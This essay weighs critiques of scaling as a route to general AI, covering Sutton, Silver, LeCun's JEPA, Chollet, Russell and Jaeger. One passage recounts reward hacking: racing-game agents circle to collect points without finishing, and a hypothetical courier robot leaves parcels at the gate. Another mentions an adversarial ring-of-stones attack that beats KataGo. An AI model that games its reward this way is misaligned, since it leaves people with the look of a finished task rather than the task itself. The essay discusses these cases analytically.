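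A common objection to scaling is that it brings diminishing returns. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of systems made of many cooperating agents, accepts that scaling works but argues that these diminishing returns are an inevitable bottleneck. The objection is weakened by the fact that a small gain in accuracy can make a large difference to long tasks. Suppose a single error at any step ruins a robot's delivery. Cutting its error rate from 2% to 1% per step doubles the length of job it can complete half the time, from 34 steps to 69, and cutting the rate by another half a percentage point would double the length again. However, this calculation assumes that errors occur at random. A robot that always makes a particular mistake, such as leaving insulin in the sun, will keep making it even if its other mistakes become rarer.

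The case for scaling therefore depends on whether models that improve on familiar tasks also improve on unfamiliar ones. So far they often have, as with METR's messier tasks and the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the jump came from scale.

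Everyone quoted here has a stake in the answer. Fortune (2025) reported that many academics regard the companies' forecasts as marketing that helps justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. But some leading critics now run companies too. Yann LeCun and David Silver have each raised more than $1 billion for a start-up based on the premise that bigger language models won't be enough.

### Imitating people or learning from experience

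In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models learn to imitate what people say and have no goals in the world, so they cannot learn from events whether an action was right. He also doubted that they were a good example of his own lesson, because they depend on a stock of human knowledge that will run out.

Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, studied under Sutton and shares much of this view. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build systems that learn entirely from their own experience, without imitating human data. Transformer reports that the company has no product yet and probably won't have one for some time.

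This position predicts that imitation will hold a system back, but the evidence from games is mixed. AlphaGo Zero overtook a network of the same design trained on human games, but AlphaStar reached the top rank only when it began by imitating people. The criticism also applies less to recent language models, since developers now train them partly by trial and error on programming and mathematics problems that a computer can check. Astra began with human text and still worked out the rules of games it hadn't seen.

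Such practice needs clear right answers, which open environments rarely provide. Sutton and Silver could raise this objection, but the problem is at least as serious for their own approach. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which agents playing a boat-racing game learned that they could score more by driving in circles and collecting points than by finishing the race. A courier robot rewarded for each quick drop-off might similarly learn to leave every parcel at the gate.

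### Predicting the gist of a scene

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks scaling language models won't produce human-level AI. He wants AI agents to have a world model, which lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", as he put it in a podcast quoted by AP. He also thinks predicting every word or pixel is the wrong way to build one, because most of that detail doesn't matter.

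His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns the present scene x and a later scene y into short codes, and a predictor P tries to work out the second code from the first. In a simplified form, training reduces

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²,

where a is the agent's action. The model never has to draw the later scene, so it can ignore the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. Like Bagatella and colleagues' maze planner, it needs some extra rule to stop it from giving every scene the same code. A robot using one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, learned to move objects on command without having seen them before.

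JEPA is a serious proposal for learning what to ignore, but details that are hard to predict can still be relevant. JEPA predicts one learned representation from another, so if the encoder omits an insulin label from both, the prediction error need not rise. DreamerV3 depended mostly on learning to reconstruct the whole image, contrary to what LeCun's argument would suggest, though evidence from one kind of model isn't conclusive. A better test would train JEPA and image-reconstructing models on the same videos, then give them a task that depends on a detail that had never mattered before.

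LeCun could be right about JEPA but wrong about language models. In Schema, a language model wrote programs that predicted the results of its moves, and those programs are world models by LeCun's definition. His case is much stronger for physical work, where much of what matters is hard to put into words or code. Altman accepts that world models matter for robotics.

World models are still at an early stage. Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs builds them, divides them into "renderers" that produce convincing pictures, "simulators" that reproduce the physical structure of a world, and "planners" that predict what a robot should do, according to AP. Renderers are the most commercially viable, but they are not a reliable way to teach robots much. Oliver Cameron, who heads another world-model company, told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are roughly where language models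 were with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Improving them will take far more data, and start-ups are already paying people to film themselves doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. LeCun's approach may therefore need as much scaling as language models did.

### Skill and the speed of learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which he distinguishes from the skills it already has. A chess program may have become skilled through more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime, and its rating is little evidence of how quickly it would learn another game.

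In 2025 Chollet argued that scaling had produced a lot of the first and little of the second. The Decoder reports that he cited models' scores on his first benchmark, which were still only about 10% after models had grown enormously up to GPT-4.5, while people score above 95%. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said large-scale pre-training had "plateaued on true generalization".

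That claim concerns pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Other uses of computation have done better. OpenAI's o3, which spends more computation while deciding, had already scored 75.7% on the same benchmark in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the benchmark's public examples. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's reaction that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". The o3 results don't contradict Chollet's claim about pre-training, but they would contradict a broader claim that no form of scaling helps with new tasks.

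Chollet's position after September 2026 is clearest from ARC Prize's analysis of Astra, which he reviewed before publication. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not an AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It also reports an all-or-nothing pattern in which leading models, once they understand a game's mechanics, generally play about as efficiently as people. Chollet had said in February that he expected models to master the benchmark in about a year, or sooner if companies targeted it, so Astra's score doesn't contradict his forecasts.

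Much now depends on how to count experience. ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves an agent makes in a game but not what it learned beforehand. A writer for Transformer contrasts her 50 supervised hours of learning to drive with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have covered. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven over 100,000 times as far. But a teenager starts driving lessons after about 90,000 waking hours of watching how things and people move, and Waymo's software didn't need every one of those miles to learn. Chollet's view would gain support if models learned new games quickly only after practising on thousands of similar ones, and lose support if they did so without that practice. Developers could help establish which is true by publishing what their models trained on.

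People may also have an inherited advantage that counting hours of experience leaves out. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggested to the publication Transformer that humans may be better at learning what is relevant in the human world without being better learners in general. If so, some of the judgment a courier uses at a front door is inherited, and a robot would have to get it from data or from its designers.

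### Whether networks always leave gaps

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the AAAI report, told Live Science that current systems rely on large *feedforward* circuits, in which information passes through a fixed series of layers. He thinks such circuits represent concepts badly. They have to be enormous even to approximate a concept, they need vast amounts of data, and they leave gaps. His example is the superhuman Go programs that ordinary players can beat. His argument applies to LeCun's networks as well as to language models.

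The ring of stones that defeats KataGo illustrates Russell's point. A short program can check whether stones form a closed ring of any size by moving from stone to neighbouring stone until it returns to the start. A network with a fixed number of layers can take only a limited number of steps, so it has to learn shortcuts for the rings that usually occur. All three defences against the attack failed, as one would expect if Russell is right.

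However, a language model that writes notes or code and reads them back runs its network many times, so the whole system is no longer a feedforward circuit. When Astra wrote its own maze solver, the program could follow a corridor of any length. Even if Russell is right about circuits, he could be wrong about agents built from them. Researchers could test this by looking for weaknesses in a program-writing agent as persistently as Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for them in KataGo.

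Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a net that always has small holes, however densely it is woven. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with a symbolic procedure and wants systems to keep revising their concepts after training. The company says that when an engineer asked its platform for a strong, flexible and light sheet, it suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and her editor then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got designs that looked similar to their admittedly untrained eyes. The example gives little reason to think that the symbolic part was necessary.

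### Whether relevance can be computed at all

The biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues make the most sweeping objection in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024). They argue that an algorithm works on a problem somebody has already defined, while living things face mostly ill-defined problems and must first pick out what matters. A rule for doing this would need a list of candidates and a standard for choosing among them, and something would have to select the list and the standard too. In their view, organisms manage because they must constantly maintain themselves to stay alive, which makes some things matter to them. Jaeger and colleagues hold that no formal system can fully capture this process.

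If this argument is right, anything that runs on a computer will fall short, including bigger language models, JEPA and symbolic programs. The argument resembles Dreyfus's regress about context and relevance, but it draws a stronger conclusion about computation itself.

A critic could accept most of their biology and still reject that conclusion. As far as anyone knows, a computer could in principle simulate the physics of an organism closely enough to reproduce its choices. Training also gives a network a standard of what matters, as evolution did for organisms, though the network's standard is often poor. And a delivery robot only needs to notice the wasps about as often as a good courier does, which doesn't require a complete account of relevance.

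The objection is also hard to test, because after any success its defenders can say that the designers had already defined the problem. This reply is reasonable for ARC-AGI-3, where people set the rules and the goals. To make the objection testable, its defenders would have to say in advance what would count against it. One candidate is a robot that works for a year in places nobody has mapped, without remote helpers or engineers adding facts, and makes serious mistakes no more often than a human courier.

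AAAI's chapter on embodied AI takes a milder position. It starts from the premise that intelligence develops through a body's interaction with a real environment, and that text leaves out the everyday knowledge writers assume their readers share. Of the respondents to that part of the survey, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. But according to the chapter, there is no intrinsic obstacle to building machines with bodies that perform as well as people. On that view, the robot could learn what matters at a front door, but it would probably need experience making deliveries to do so.
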